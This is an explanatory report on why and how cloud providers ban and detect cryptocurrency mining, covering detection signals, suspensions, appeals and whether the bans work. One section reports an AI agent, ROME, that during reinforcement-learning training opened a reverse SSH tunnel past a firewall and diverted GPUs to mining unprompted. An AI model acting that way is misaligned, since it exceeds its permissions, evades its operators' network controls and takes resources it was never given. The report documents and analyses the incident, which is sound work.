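The proportion of fraudulent to legitimate customers is reversed for large AI training runs. Hardly anyone can start one with a stolen credit card, because the customer needs thousands of scarce chips for weeks and usually has to reserve them by contract. Nearly all these customers are therefore companies that the provider knows and wants. A clause banning all large training runs would turn away a lot of legitimate business and prevent very little fraud.

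Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog of commercial contracts. Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI under an October 2025 agreement, so refusing OpenAI's workloads would have reduced the value of that stake as well as Microsoft's sales. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024 and built a very large cluster of its own AI chips for Anthropic to use. Google is both an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers.

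Other frontier developers, including Google, Meta and xAI, train models in data centres they run themselves, where cloud contract terms don't apply. Because of this and the partnerships, few developers of the largest models rent from a company with no stake in their success. OpenAI has somewhat reduced its dependence on any one provider by adding suppliers, including Oracle, CoreWeave and AWS. More companies could now refuse its business, but a refusal by any one of them would do less harm.

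A provider also has more to lose by turning away a large AI customer than by suspending a miner. When AWS suspends a miner, it can rent the general-purpose processors to someone else within minutes. But a data centre full of AI chips may have been built around one customer's plans, and finding another tenant of that size could take months.

A voluntary clause would therefore probably restrict newcomers most. A provider could require approval for an unknown company's request for 5,000 chips and lose little by refusing, while letting a partner have twenty times as many without approval. The clause might still be useful, since a developer with no reputation to protect may be more reckless than a well-known one.

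Providers' motive for banning mining does apply to AI work that threatens the provider itself. If a customer's AI system attacked neighbouring accounts, or broke into outside companies from the provider's network, the provider would have the same reasons to stop it as it has to stop a hijacker, whoever the customer was. Those reasons would justify a rule against such conduct during training, but they give the provider no self-interested reason to refuse a training run that causes no such harm, even if the resulting model might be dangerous later.

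### Miners who became landlords to AI

CoreWeave, now one of the largest specialised AI clouds, began in 2017 as a mining company called Atlantic Crypto. It mined Ethereum with GPUs and started renting them out when mining became less profitable. It later bought far more powerful chips for AI. Microsoft accounted for 62% of its revenue in 2024, and OpenAI signed a contract with it in March 2025 worth up to $11.9 billion.

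Switching to AI has been harder for Bitcoin miners, because their chips can only mine. They can offer land, buildings and, most importantly, a connection to the electricity grid, which a new data centre may wait years for. VanEck (2026), an investment firm with exposure to bitcoin, reports that the 11 largest listed American miners cut their mining by about 7 quintillion hashes a second in the first quarter of 2026, as they leased power capacity to AI hyperscalers for 10 to 15 years. The cut was well under 1% of all Bitcoin mining, so the move had only begun to show in the figures. But leases that long commit a site to AI through many swings in the price of bitcoin.

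These companies owned mining machines, paid no cloud rent and understood mining as well as anyone, yet they preferred AI tenants. Commercial reasons seem unlikely to lead them, or the hyperscalers that lease their sites, to adopt a clause against large training runs.

### When Microsoft cut off a customer it valued

Providers sometimes refuse customers they would rather keep. On 25 September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services it sold to a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. According to press reports, this was Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit.

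On 6 August, a joint investigation by the *Guardian* and two Israeli outlets had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Azure. The unit had turned to Microsoft because its own systems couldn't hold so much, according to Lawfare's account of the investigation. The recordings took up as much as 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data centre, according to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. Microsoft (2025) said on 15 August that its standard terms prohibited this kind of use, and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

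The investigators never looked at the recordings. Microsoft's president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company doesn't open customers' content in such investigations and had used only its own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages. Those records supported parts of the *Guardian*'s report, with evidence that the unit had used Dutch storage and AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

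So Microsoft could see how much storage the customer was using and where, but it needed outsiders to tell it what the storage was for. It had carried out an internal review that year, with help from a law firm, after earlier reports about the Israeli military's use of its technology. It disabled the services only after a second review, seven weeks after the article. ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft disables cloud services for Israeli intel unit citing surveillance misuse* reported that employees had also been protesting and that some had occupied Smith's office. An AI developer's purpose would be at least as hard to infer from a bill, and newspapers investigate few training runs.

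Microsoft acted under a rule about the purpose of the work. Storing thousands of terabytes of audio is ordinary on Azure and violates the rule only if the audio comes from mass surveillance of civilians. A mining clause is much easier to apply because mining itself is the violation. Microsoft later said in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* that it had given the ministry a chance to show that its use was within the terms, a step that matters much more when the rule depends on purpose.

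Microsoft gave up only part of its business with the ministry and continued to provide it with software, cloud services and language translation. A spokesperson for No Azure for Apartheid, the employees' campaign, said that Microsoft had disabled "only a small subset of services to only one unit", as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Microsoft didn't publish what those services were worth, so outsiders can't compare the lost revenue with the harm from the protests and bad publicity.

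The case is still evidence that a cloud company will sometimes refuse business it wants. No court or regulator had ordered Microsoft to act. Smith justified the decision by saying that, like every company, "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers", which would also cover an AI training run. Microsoft has since promised stricter reviews before it signs contracts for national security work, and an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* called the failure to examine the data a major gap. Closing it would have required Microsoft to read a customer's files, and its other customers expect it not to read theirs.

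### The rival down the road

The unit didn't have to stop its work. Ynet reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre soon after the *Guardian*'s article, possibly to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to questions about this. According to ComplexDiscovery, Israeli officials later said the unit had backed up its data before Microsoft cut off access. Microsoft, relying on press reports, wrote that the ministry had apparently planned to move the data to a competing cloud platform.

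Whether a rival would take the customer matters far less for mining. If Google throws out a miner who is paying with a stolen card, it avoids an unpaid bill even if the miner then goes to Oracle. Each provider gets the full benefit of its own ban, so the bans could spread without an agreement between competitors.

Most of the benefit of refusing dangerous AI work goes to the public, and it depends on whether the customer can go elsewhere. Suppose that refusing a customer loses the provider R in profit, that the work would do expected harm H, and that the customer has a probability m of finding another provider. The provider loses R in either case, but the refusal prevents only (1 − m) × H of expected harm. If rivals are eager for the business, m is close to 1, and the provider gives up its profit while preventing almost none of the harm.

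However, moving a large training run is harder than moving files. The developer may have written its software for one company's chips, and a rival provider may not have tens of thousands of suitable chips free. A refusal could then delay the work by months, even if every other provider would accept it. The value of the delay depends on the danger. It could give a government time to look at the project, but it wouldn't help much if the developer finished the same model a few months later.

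A common rule would lower m for every provider. If all large providers had to refuse the same work, none would lose the customer to a competitor by complying, and a developer couldn't look for the provider with the loosest reading of its terms. Providers could try to agree on such a rule themselves, but competition authorities might object to rivals jointly turning away customers, and any company that left the agreement would gain the business the others had refused. A law would address both problems within one country, but developers could still go abroad.

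The rule would also have to apply to whoever operates the chips, including a company that uses them for its own work. If it applied only when one company rents chips to another, a developer could escape it by building its own data centre, as several of the largest developers already have.

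## How cloud providers detect mining

To enforce a mining clause, a provider must be able to tell miners apart from other customers who keep their processors busy. Mining is one of the easiest workloads to recognise because mining software has to stay in contact with other computers, runs one of a few published algorithms, and behaves in much the same way wherever it runs.

### Why miners look alike

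If the AWS machine in the earlier Monero example mined alone, it would win a block about every 47 days on average and have a 53% chance of winning nothing in its first 30 days. A hijacker can't wait that long, because the account's owner may see the bill first.

Most miners therefore join a mining pool, which combines its members' computing power and divides the rewards in proportion to their contributions. The pool sends its members work, and they send back "shares", which are hashes that meet an easier target set by the pool but usually miss the currency's real one. The pool uses the shares to measure how much work each member has done. A few pools do most of the mining. *CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that in November 2023 the ten largest held over 92% of the computing power behind Bitcoin, and that the same was true of Monero and of the Ethereum offshoots that still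 use proof of work.

Miners and pools mostly communicate through a protocol called Stratum. The miner subscribes and logs in, then repeatedly receives jobs and submits shares for as long as it runs. The messages are short and regular. More than half of the mining packets that Shi and colleagues examined were between 105 and 110 bytes long, compared with less than 10% of ordinary packets. Encryption hides the contents of these messages, but an observer can still see their size and timing.

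Mining calculations also vary little, because a miner has to use its currency's own hash function for the results to be worth anything. Hijackers also reuse each other's software, much of it built on XMRig, a free Monero miner. In *CryptoGuard*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran 123 malicious miners from four families and could sort them all into two groups by behaviour.

### What each signal reveals and misses

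Before a program connects to a pool by name, it looks up the pool's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. A provider can compare these lookups with a list of known pools without touching the customer's machine. A match is good evidence of mining, since few people other than miners have reason to contact a pool, but it doesn't show that any mining followed the lookup. The list also misses pools that nobody has found yet, and it needs constant updating because pools change their addresses.

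Records of the connection itself show which outside address a machine contacted, how long the connection lasted, how much data it carried and which port it used. A port is a number that identifies the service at the other end, and some port numbers, such as 3333, are common among mining pools. If the traffic is unencrypted, a firewall can also recognise the Stratum messages directly. Most pools now offer encryption, which hides these messages but not the pattern of a small, steady exchange that lasts for hours. Harmless programs can produce a similar pattern, for example by reporting a server's condition every few seconds.

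Finding a known mining program on the machine is closer to proof. A scanner compares files on the disk, or data in memory, with signatures of mining software. A file on the disk may never have run, but a match in memory usually means the program is running or ran recently. The scanner will miss software that nobody has catalogued, and it has to read the customer's data, which is far more intrusive than counting packets.

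Steady full use of a processor is easy to measure from outside the virtual machine, but it is weak evidence of mining, because video rendering, weather simulation and AI training use processors the same way. Checking processor use also misses many miners. Park and colleagues tested a rule from earlier research that flags any program using more than 10% of a processor. On average it caught 74% of the miners in one group and 68% in the other, even though the threshold was low enough to flag plenty of ordinary software.

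The sudden creation of many machines can warn a provider before much mining has taken place. Hijackers start as many machines as they can, and the provider has a record of every order. A surge in orders may indicate a takeover or fraud, but it doesn't show what the machines are used for. An online shop preparing for a sale may order machines just as suddenly, while a customer who mines on machines it has rented for years won't trigger an alarm.

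Miners who want to hide can weaken any one of these signals, so detection services combine several.

### What GuardDuty watches

AWS sells a threat detection service called GuardDuty, which customers turn on for their own accounts. AWS explains in an undated post on its security blog that the service draws on four kinds of data:

- Flow logs record connections to and from the customer's machines, including addresses, ports and the amount of data, but not the contents.
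- DNS queries show which domain names the machines looked up, and GuardDuty checks them for names connected with mining.
- CloudTrail events are a log of commands to the account, such as an order for new machines or a change of permissions.
- Runtime telemetry comes from small programs, called agents, that run inside the customer's machines and observe what other programs do there.

AWS can collect the first three from its own network and systems. The agents work only if the customer switches on a feature called Runtime Monitoring. Network data can show that a machine is in contact with a pool, while an agent can report that mining software has started. GuardDuty has a separate alert for this, with "CryptoMinerExecuted" in its name.

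GuardDuty compares activity with lists of known threats and also uses machine learning to establish what is normal for an account and flag departures from it. This helps with ambiguous signals such as heavy GPU use, which is normal for an animation studio but worth investigating at a firm that has only ever hosted a website. AWS recommends setting separate alarms for unusual use of processors, GPUs and the network. It also recommends keeping an inventory of installed programs and blocking outbound connections to mining pools. Blocking these connections stops most mining, even if no one detects it.

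AWS says customers who put all of this in place can cut the time it takes to notice mining from "days or weeks to minutes", but it gives no measurements or error rates.

### How Google scans a machine from outside

Google's equivalent, VM Threat Detection, scans a customer's virtual machine without installing anything on it. Google runs the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical server into virtual machines and controls their access to memory, so it can read a running machine's memory from outside, without pausing the machine or using its processor time. A hijacker who has taken over the virtual machine has no control over the scanner.

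According to Google Cloud, the scanner examines the names of running programs, how much processor time each uses, the machine code they execute and the processor's built-in activity counters. It then looks for mining software in two ways. The first is to hash pages of memory and compare the results with hashes from known mining programs. This method is very specific, but a page that differs by a single byte has a completely different hash, so it won't match.

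The second method searches memory for patterns that mining programs share, such as the constants in their proof-of-work algorithms. A miner needs these fixed numbers to get a valid result, so they stay the same when somebody modifies the rest of the program. The constants in SHA-256, Bitcoin's hash function, also appear in ordinary security software, so a good pattern has to include something more specific to mining. If both methods find the same threat, Google reports the two findings together.

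Google scans a machine's memory as soon as the customer creates the machine and every 30 minutes after that. A miner that starts just after a scan could run for nearly half an hour before the next one. On a thousand machines at about $10 an hour each, that would cost the account holder roughly $5,000. Google also copies the machine's disks at least once a day and searches the copies for known malware.

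The memory scan doesn't work on machines with encrypted memory, which Google calls Confidential VMs. They encrypt data as it leaves the processor for memory, so the hypervisor can read only scrambled contents. When Google launched the scanner, it also presented this limit as a matter of trust, promising in *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection* that it would never process memory from confidential machines. Companies choose these machines for sensitive work because they don't want the cloud provider to be able to read their data. The provider can still check lookups, connections, processor use and account records. The scanner also doesn't support machines with Arm processors, and its coverage of miners on Windows is limited.

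Google at first left its cryptomining scanner off by default to avoid false positives, according to The Record's *Google Cloud adds new cryptomining threat detection capability*. It now turns the scanner on automatically for customers who pay for the premium tier of its security product, though they can turn it off.

### Protecting customers and policing them

GuardDuty and Google's scanner both exist to protect customers from intruders. They send their findings to the customer, who decides what to do. Customers who mine on purpose have no reason to switch on such a tool, because it would only report their own mining to them.

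When Google announced its offer to reimburse victims of cryptojacking, a senior director at Google Cloud told Weiss that the company was "confident in our ability to prevent crypto mining from happening". She was speaking about premium-tier customers who have the detection tools, so her statement is weak evidence of how Google would catch a paying customer who ignored its rule against unapproved mining. Google Cloud doesn't mention enforcing that rule in its description of the scanner.

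AWS discloses somewhat more about its monitoring, at least for miners who asked for approval first. Its post describes how to request approval to mine under clause 1.25. The current terms no longer offer that option, so the post probably predates the outright ban. Applicants had to explain their business case, their security measures, how they would manage the cost, how many machines they wanted and what kind of mining they would do. AWS then monitored approved miners to check that they caused no abuse reports, didn't slow the service and kept to the agreed design. Its stated aim was to protect performance and security.

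AWS does not explain in the post how it finds miners who never asked for permission. It could use most of the same signals, because it runs the network, the servers and the billing system. It also has evidence that an individual customer lacks, such as a payment card used on fifty new accounts. Providers have good reason to keep their methods private, since miners could use the details to avoid detection. But outsiders therefore can't tell how many deliberate miners the providers catch, or how often they suspect the wrong customer.

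Reading memory to enforce a ban would be harder to justify than reading it to protect the customer. A customer who turns on Google's scanner has agreed to the inspection and benefits from it. Microsoft has said it doesn't open customers' content even when investigating a suspected violation of its terms. A provider with that policy would have to identify miners mainly from network traffic, processor use and account records.

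### How well academic detectors perform

Researchers do publish error rates, but from laboratories and campus networks rather than commercial clouds. CryptoCatch, a system by Shi and colleagues, looks for mining in encrypted network traffic in two steps. First, a classifier examines the size and timing of packets in groups of ten and flags connections that resemble mining. The system then sends the suspicious address a miner's opening message in the Stratum protocol and checks whether the reply matches what a mining pool would send.

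They tested it on six hours of traffic from a campus network, with 28,074 encrypted connections, of which 150 were mining. At its more sensitive setting, the classifier found 132 of the 150, or 88%, compared with 99% on the data used to develop it. It also wrongly flagged 3.85% of the non-mining connections, which is more than a thousand false alarms, so about nine in ten of its flags were wrong. The second step removed all the false alarms and kept the 132 correct flags.

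The second step works well because a pool has to respond to anyone who asks to join. In a separate test, it identified 147 of 149 pool addresses, and the two it missed both served miners running in web browsers. Shi and colleagues point out that their system can't distinguish a researcher studying mining from someone who wants the coins. A person would therefore have had to check the customer's purpose to apply Microsoft's former exception for security research.

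Park and colleagues' CryptoGuard works inside the machine and monitors system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file or give up its turn on the processor. It first counts the different kinds of call on each machine. If the mix looks suspicious, it then examines the order of each program's calls. The whole process takes about 85 seconds.

Park and colleagues ran their 123 miners on 50 virtual machines alongside ordinary web servers and databases. They report F1 scores, averaged over two machine learning models, of 96.12% for the first check and 92.26% for the second. An F1 score combines the share of miners that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On the second check, one model scored 97% and the other 88%. The table gives the better model's results for each check. Its false positive rates are 100% minus the share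 of harmless machines or programs that the model classified correctly.

| Detector | Evidence | Miners correctly identified | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoCatch, classifier alone | Size and timing of encrypted packets | 88% | 3.85% |
| CryptoCatch, with a check of the suspected pool | The same, plus the pool's reply | 88% | None in the test |
| CryptoGuard, whole machines | Counts of system calls | 95% | 2.4% |
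| CryptoGuard, single programs over 30 seconds | Order of system calls | 94% and 98% for the two groups | 0.6% |

These results probably overstate how well CryptoGuard works. For the first check, Park and colleagues trained their models on the first 168 seconds of each recording and tested them on the last 90, so the test shows only that the models could recognise miners they had already seen, not new ones. The harmless programs were all web servers and databases, with no AI training or scientific computing, which would have been harder to tell apart from mining.

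The way a detector is tested can greatly change its score, as Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026) showed in *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*. They found no public dataset of mining in real clouds, so they used two datasets of other network attacks instead. On one, a model scored over 99.99%, but mostly because the attacks had taken place in blocks of time and the model could identify them by their timestamps. On the other, six models all scored above 99.5% when the test contained familiar kinds of attack, but between 77% and 80% when some kinds were new.

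Chakravorty and Elsayed's figures don't measure how well anyone detects mining, but they do show what happens when the thing a detector looks for is rare. Five of their models had a false positive rate of only 3.8%, yet about 57% of their flags were wrong, because there were 35 innocent records for every attack. If a share b of machines are mining, and a detector catches a share r of them and wrongly flags a share f of the others, then the share of its flags that are correct is:

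r × b ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose one machine in a thousand is mining. If a detector catches 96.6% of miners and has a false positive rate of 3.8%, only about 2.5% of the machines it flags will be mining. For half of its flags to be correct, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. A second, independent check is therefore very important, particularly if the provider intends to suspend the customer. The mining pool's reply is an excellent check, but an AI training run doesn't need to contact any outside server that could confirm what it is.

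### An AI agent that mined during its own training

Cloud security alerts have also exposed mining that no person appears to have ordered. *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of ROME, an AI agent that writes software and carries out other tasks on a computer. Researchers affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese company that owns Alibaba Cloud, trained the agent on the company's machines.

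ROME was trained partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and the training process strengthens behaviour that leads to success. It could run commands and use software tools inside a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from other systems.

Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of security violations from a team's training servers. Some were attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some of the traffic resembled mining. The team first suspected a conventional cause, such as a badly configured network control or an intruder, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals in several training runs.

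The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its own training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes when the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the actions itself. In what the team considered the most striking case, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. Such a tunnel starts inside a protected network and lets an outside computer send commands back through it, so it gets past a firewall that blocks only incoming connections. The agent had also diverted GPUs from training to cryptocurrency mining. None of its task instructions included tunneling or mining, and it needed neither to complete the tasks.

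*Let It Flow* calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of an agent learning to use tools by itself, but doesn't explain how mining would have helped with a programming task. The team searched the logs of its entire dataset for similar behaviour. It then built new training tasks with hidden security traps and examples of how to complete them safely. It also tightened the restrictions on the model, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

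The only evidence for this is the team's own account. Wang and colleagues don't name the currency, reproduce the agent's commands, or say how long the mining lasted, how much it earned, or whose account was set to receive the coins. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the agent set out to mine or ran a program that happened to contain a miner. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded when Axios asked for comment in March 2026. Still, the team had little reason to invent an embarrassing failure of its own security, and matching the alerts to the agent's logs was a sensible way to look for the cause.

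Processor use would have been almost useless for detecting the mining in this case, because the GPUs were there to train a model and the team expected them to be busy. The outbound network traffic revealed the mining. The firewall could identify the servers that the traffic came from, but the team needed its private training logs to connect the traffic to the agent. A cloud company with only the network data would have seen a customer who appeared to be mining.

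## What happens after a project is flagged for mining

When a cloud customer appears to be mining, the customer may be mining on purpose, a hijacker may be mining on the customer's machines, or an unrelated program may look like a miner. The provider often can't tell which at first and may stop the machines before it finds out.

### From a flag to an appeal at Google

Google Cloud customers group their machines, data and permissions into projects. Google runs algorithms that look for projects breaking its rules. When the algorithms flag a project, Google emails its owner the reason and instructions for fixing the problem, according to Google's FAQ. The owner has a limited time to fix it and respond through an appeals page. If the owner doesn't respond in time, Google may suspend the project. In a security emergency, it may do so without warning.

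In its newer guidance on abuse notices, Google Cloud treats the owner of a flagged project as a probable victim. It says that mining alerts usually follow a compromise, such as a leaked credential, and advises customers to review the project's activity logs, stop any unauthorised mining and secure the account.

When Google suspends a project, it shuts down everything the project is running and locks its users out, according to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*. After nine months Google marks the project for deletion, and it completes the deletion about 30 days later, though it removes some stored data much sooner. An owner who wants the data back has to appeal.

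In the appeal, the owner must explain what caused the problem, what they have done about it, whether the behaviour was intentional and whether someone had broken into the project. An owner who thinks the algorithm made a mistake also gives a business justification explaining what the work is for. A Google employee then reviews the appeal.

Google has become less definite about how long appeals take. In April 2024, Google Cloud promised a reply within two business days. By December 2024, it had added "in most cases", and its newer guidance gives no timeframe. Khaled_m (2025), in *No response to an appeal for a suspension of project*, complained on a Google security forum of hearing nothing for more than eight days. The forum's manager replied that such appeals "frequently take much longer" than two days and that, judging by other customers' reports, some take two to four weeks. Google had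 suspended that project over suspected intrusion attempts, so mining appeals may be faster or slower.

### Deadlines at AWS

AWS appears more generous at first. Clause 1.4 of its service terms gives customers two business days after a notice to remove "Prohibited Content" before AWS removes it or suspends the service. Prohibited Content covers content that breaks the law, infringes someone's rights or violates a material term of the agreement.

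AWS may give a miner two days, but the miner probably couldn't rely on this. Mining software might count as content, but clause 1.25 forbids mining as a use, and AWS has a separate power to suspend customers over their use of the services. Its Customer Agreement of June 2026 lets it suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" for a material breach, or if the customer's use poses a security risk, could harm AWS's systems or could be fraudulent. Even clause 1.4 lets AWS act without notice against content that may disrupt or threaten its services.

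AWS also sets a shorter deadline for answering an abuse notice, warning customers that it may block their resources or suspend their account if they don't respond within 24 hours. They can ask for more time, which AWS calls an exceptional request. A suspended customer still owes any charges AWS bills for the suspension period, and AWS can terminate the agreement if the customer hasn't fixed the problem within 30 days.

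A customer whose account was hijacked is still subject to these consequences. Unless AWS broke the agreement, the customer is responsible for everything that happens under the account, whether or not they authorized it.

### Customers who say they weren't mining

Google says that its algorithms flag legitimate behaviour as malicious only in "extremely rare instances". Its user forums contain many complaints from people who say it happened to them. These accounts are unverified, and the people posting them have a reason to protest their innocence. The complaints can't be used to estimate the error rate, since customers with no problem have nothing to post about, but they do show what an accusation of mining looks like to the customer.

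Mehta (2018), in *VM Suspended for mining cryptocurrency*, reported that Google had suspended a simple web server on a free trial. In an email, Google accused the project of mining for four minutes, from 16:48 to 16:52 Pacific time on 28 June. Mehta had first posted about a suspension hours earlier, so the email must either concern a second incident or give the wrong time. The short duration doesn't prove a mistake, because contact with a known mining pool can be detected in seconds. A Google support employee added that a proxy server passing traffic between miners and a pool could also trigger the detector without mining itself.

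*Project repeatedly suspended* (Harrison, 2019) describes what looks more like a real error. Harrison was a paying hobbyist whose program took data from a database, worked on it for an hour or two, then restarted with the next batch. Google suspended the project for apparent mining, reinstated it two days after an appeal, and suspended it again a week later. This happened four times. Google's billing support couldn't explain why the project had been suspended or reinstated, but promised it wouldn't be suspended again. Harrison complained that the documentation had nothing on "how to avoid the appearance of mining cryptocurrency".

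Small-scale machine learning has also led to a suspension for suspected mining. In *GCP falsely tagging and suspending Compute Engine for Cryptomining*, Adarsh S (2020) describes using a scheduling program to start machine learning jobs on Google's free tier. Google flagged the machine several times and reactivated it once, then suspended the whole project just as the business was getting its first clients.

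A customer may also be unable to investigate the accusation. *Project suspended for alleged crypto mining* is an account by White, the founder of PoolParty, a web app for live entertainment events. White had appealed on 8 December, in 2025 or earlier, but could no longer see the project's logs, permissions, billing or security settings. White asked Google which machine or time period had triggered the flag, because White could not find an intruder or fix a fault without that information. Google's appeal form asks customers to explain such problems.

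davedw, in *Project stopped due to "potential violation*, had a program that checked a website's data feed very frequently and posted new products to a chat channel. The replies to the appeal were standard text about mining, then stopped. Customers without a paid support plan can't open a technical support case, so davedw copied the old machine, started the copy and expected Google to stop that one too. A thief who still controlled an account could do the same.

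Some of these people were probably wrong about their own machines. Ts'o (2019), in *Google Cloud project suspended, because of cryptocurrency mining*, told another surprised customer that criminals very commonly take over badly secured machines and mine on them without the owner's knowledge. This could have happened to tamimj, in *Project keeps getting incorrectly flagged for "mining crypto" and suspends VMs*, who ran two ordinary web servers and had never mined anything. The flag would then be correct, even though the customer was blameless. Reinstatement doesn't prove that a flag was wrong, because Google also reinstates customers who have removed an intruder.

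Paul Nash, a Google product manager, answered some of the criticism in Harrison's thread. He wrote that people review suspensions, that they sometimes make mistakes, and that the checks meant to catch those mistakes sometimes fail. He said that most violations come from new accounts, and that customers with an established relationship get warnings and grace periods first. He also warned against drawing conclusions from a handful of forum posts, given the vast number of customers.

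### How rare errors add up

Google's statement and the complaints can both be true. Suppose that a provider has 1,000,000 projects and that mining takes place in 5,000 of them. Its detector catches 95% of the mining and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other projects. It then makes 4,750 correct flags and 995 wrong ones:

0.95 × 5,000 = 4,750

0.001 × 995,000 = 995

995 ÷ (4,750 + 995) ≈ 17%

In a hypothetical example, an ordinary customer has a one in a thousand chance of being falsely flagged, which a provider could fairly call rare, yet about one in six flagged projects is innocent. The real share could be very different, because it depends heavily on the detector's error rate and the number of projects that mine, and Google publishes neither.

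| Projects with mining, out of 1,000,000 | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Innocent share of flagged projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 4,750 | 995 | 17% |
| 5,000 | 0.01% | 4,750 | About 100 | 2% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 4,750 | 9,950 | 68% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 475 | About 1,000 | 68% |

The last row implies that a successful ban would make the provider's flags less reliable. If the rule drove out nine in ten miners and the detector stayed the same, the provider would wrongly flag as many innocent projects as before, and these would make up most of its flags. It would need a better detector to keep the same proportion of correct flags.

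Human review helps if it comes before the suspension. If a reviewer caught nine in ten of the 995 errors without dismissing any real mining, about 100 wrong suspensions would remain, or 2% of all suspensions. Nash didn't say whether Google's reviewers look at a case before or after the machines stop. In Harrison's case, each correction came two days after the shutdown.

The example also wrongly assumes that every project faces the same risk of being flagged by mistake. A detector makes mistakes about programs that resemble mining, so it will tend to flag the same program each time that program runs. Most customers will never be wrongly flagged, but a few who run long, repetitive calculations may be flagged every week unless the provider records that it has cleared them.

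The 17% also excludes customers whose machines a hijacker was using, because they are counted among the 4,750 correct flags. If most mining in the cloud is theft, most people who receive a mining notice have done nothing worse than secure their account badly.

### Whether there is less mining

Measuring what a ban achieves would require comparing how much mining took place before and after the provider introduced it. Microsoft had a good opportunity to do this when it extended its ban to paying customers in December 2022, but neither Microsoft, AWS nor Google seems to have published such a comparison.

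The best-known figure, Google's finding that 65% of compromised cloud accounts were used for mining, is old. According to Weiss, Google published it in September 2022, and it covers the second quarter of that year. The figure is also a share of break-ins, so it could fall without any drop in mining if another crime became more common.

More recent data are very different. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) covers the second half of 2025 and includes incidents that Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, investigated across several companies' clouds. Intruders were after data in 73% of these incidents, committed fraud or financial theft in another 15%, and used ransomware in 3%. Mining has no category of its own, so it can make up at most the remaining 9%. For more than half of that remainder, the report's examples involve sending phishing messages from hijacked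 services.

The 65% and less-than-9% figures cover different groups, so they don't show that mining's share of break-ins fell. The 2022 figure was about compromised accounts, while Mandiant's clients are organisations that called in specialists. A company is much more likely to do that over stolen customer records than over a large bill. Neither figure shows how many accounts miners broke into, or how much of the mining on AWS and Azure is theft.

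Google's report shows that miners are still active and quick to exploit new flaws. In early December 2025, the public learned of a serious flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites. The flaw, nicknamed React2Shell, let outsiders run commands on a website's server without a password or leaked key. Within about 48 hours, attackers in several incidents had used it to install XMRig, the free Monero miner.

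Google Cloud advises customers to block attacks on a new flaw within 24 hours, for example with a filter in front of the website, and to install the full fix within 72 hours. A customer who installed the fix on time but was late to block attacks could still have had a miner on the server for a day. In November 2025, miners also exploited a flaw in XWiki, a program for running shared websites.

If White's suspension was in December 2025, it came within days of the React2Shell disclosure. White didn't say whether PoolParty used React, but many web apps do, and the founder of one might well have had a miner on the server without knowing it. The logs could have shown whether this happened to PoolParty.

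These attacks were part of a wider change in how criminals break in. Attackers got in through flaws in customers' software in 44.5% of the Google Cloud intrusions studied in the second half of 2025, up from 2.9% in the first half. The share that involved weak or missing credentials fell from 47.1% to 27.2%. Google suggests that its stronger default protections may have pushed attackers toward software flaws, an explanation that flatters Google but fits the figures. Either way, the attackers were responding to how easily they could get in, and a clause in the victim's contract doesn't affect that.

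### Google's offer to pay the bill

Google normally makes customers pay the charges when someone mines on resources they failed to secure. The main exception is an offer, launched in June 2023 and still open in 2026, to cover up to $1 million of mining costs. Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program* sets out the terms, which are much narrower than one would expect from the $1 million figure.

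To be eligible, the customer must pay for the premium or enterprise tier of Google's security product and follow its list of precautions, according to Google Cloud's *Cryptomining detection best practices*. The cover applies only to ordinary Linux virtual machines. It excludes machines with encrypted memory, Windows machines and several other Google services that can run a customer's code, including Cloud Run, which PoolParty used. It also excludes mining that the customer started.

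Google covers only the costs from the start of the mining until it issues an alert, and the customer pays for everything after that. Suppose a thief starts a thousand machines at about $10 an hour each, adding about $10,000 an hour to the bill. If Google issues an alert after 30 minutes and the customer shuts the machines down a day later, Google would cover about $5,000 and the customer would owe about $240,000. At that rate, the attack would have to go unnoticed for about 100 hours to reach the $1 million limit.

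A customer may not receive even the $5,000 if Google warns it early. Some alerts that count as notice concern signs of a coming attack, such as leaked credentials, so Google could issue one before any mining begins. The customer must claim within 30 days of the start of the attack. Google pays in credits for its own services, which expire after 12 months. A customer can receive at most $1 million in any 12-month period, and Google can end the programme on 30 days' notice.

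When the offer began, the Google Cloud director whom Weiss interviewed called it a way to "put our money where our mouth is". The offer gives Google a reason to detect mining quickly on the machines it covers, but no reason to avoid false alarms, because an alert ends Google's liability even if the alert is wrong.

### Open miners and thieves

A ban affects customers who would mine openly differently from thieves. Open miners have agreed to the contract and have an account to lose, so the clause probably deters them. But there were never many of them, since mining on a rented machine loses money at ordinary prices.

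AWS has a more fitting penalty for mining on free computing. Under its free tier terms, it may charge these customers its standard rates for everything they used, and may also suspend them. The charges turn a small profit into a large loss for a miner who gave a real name and a working payment card, but don't affect someone who opened the account with a stolen card.

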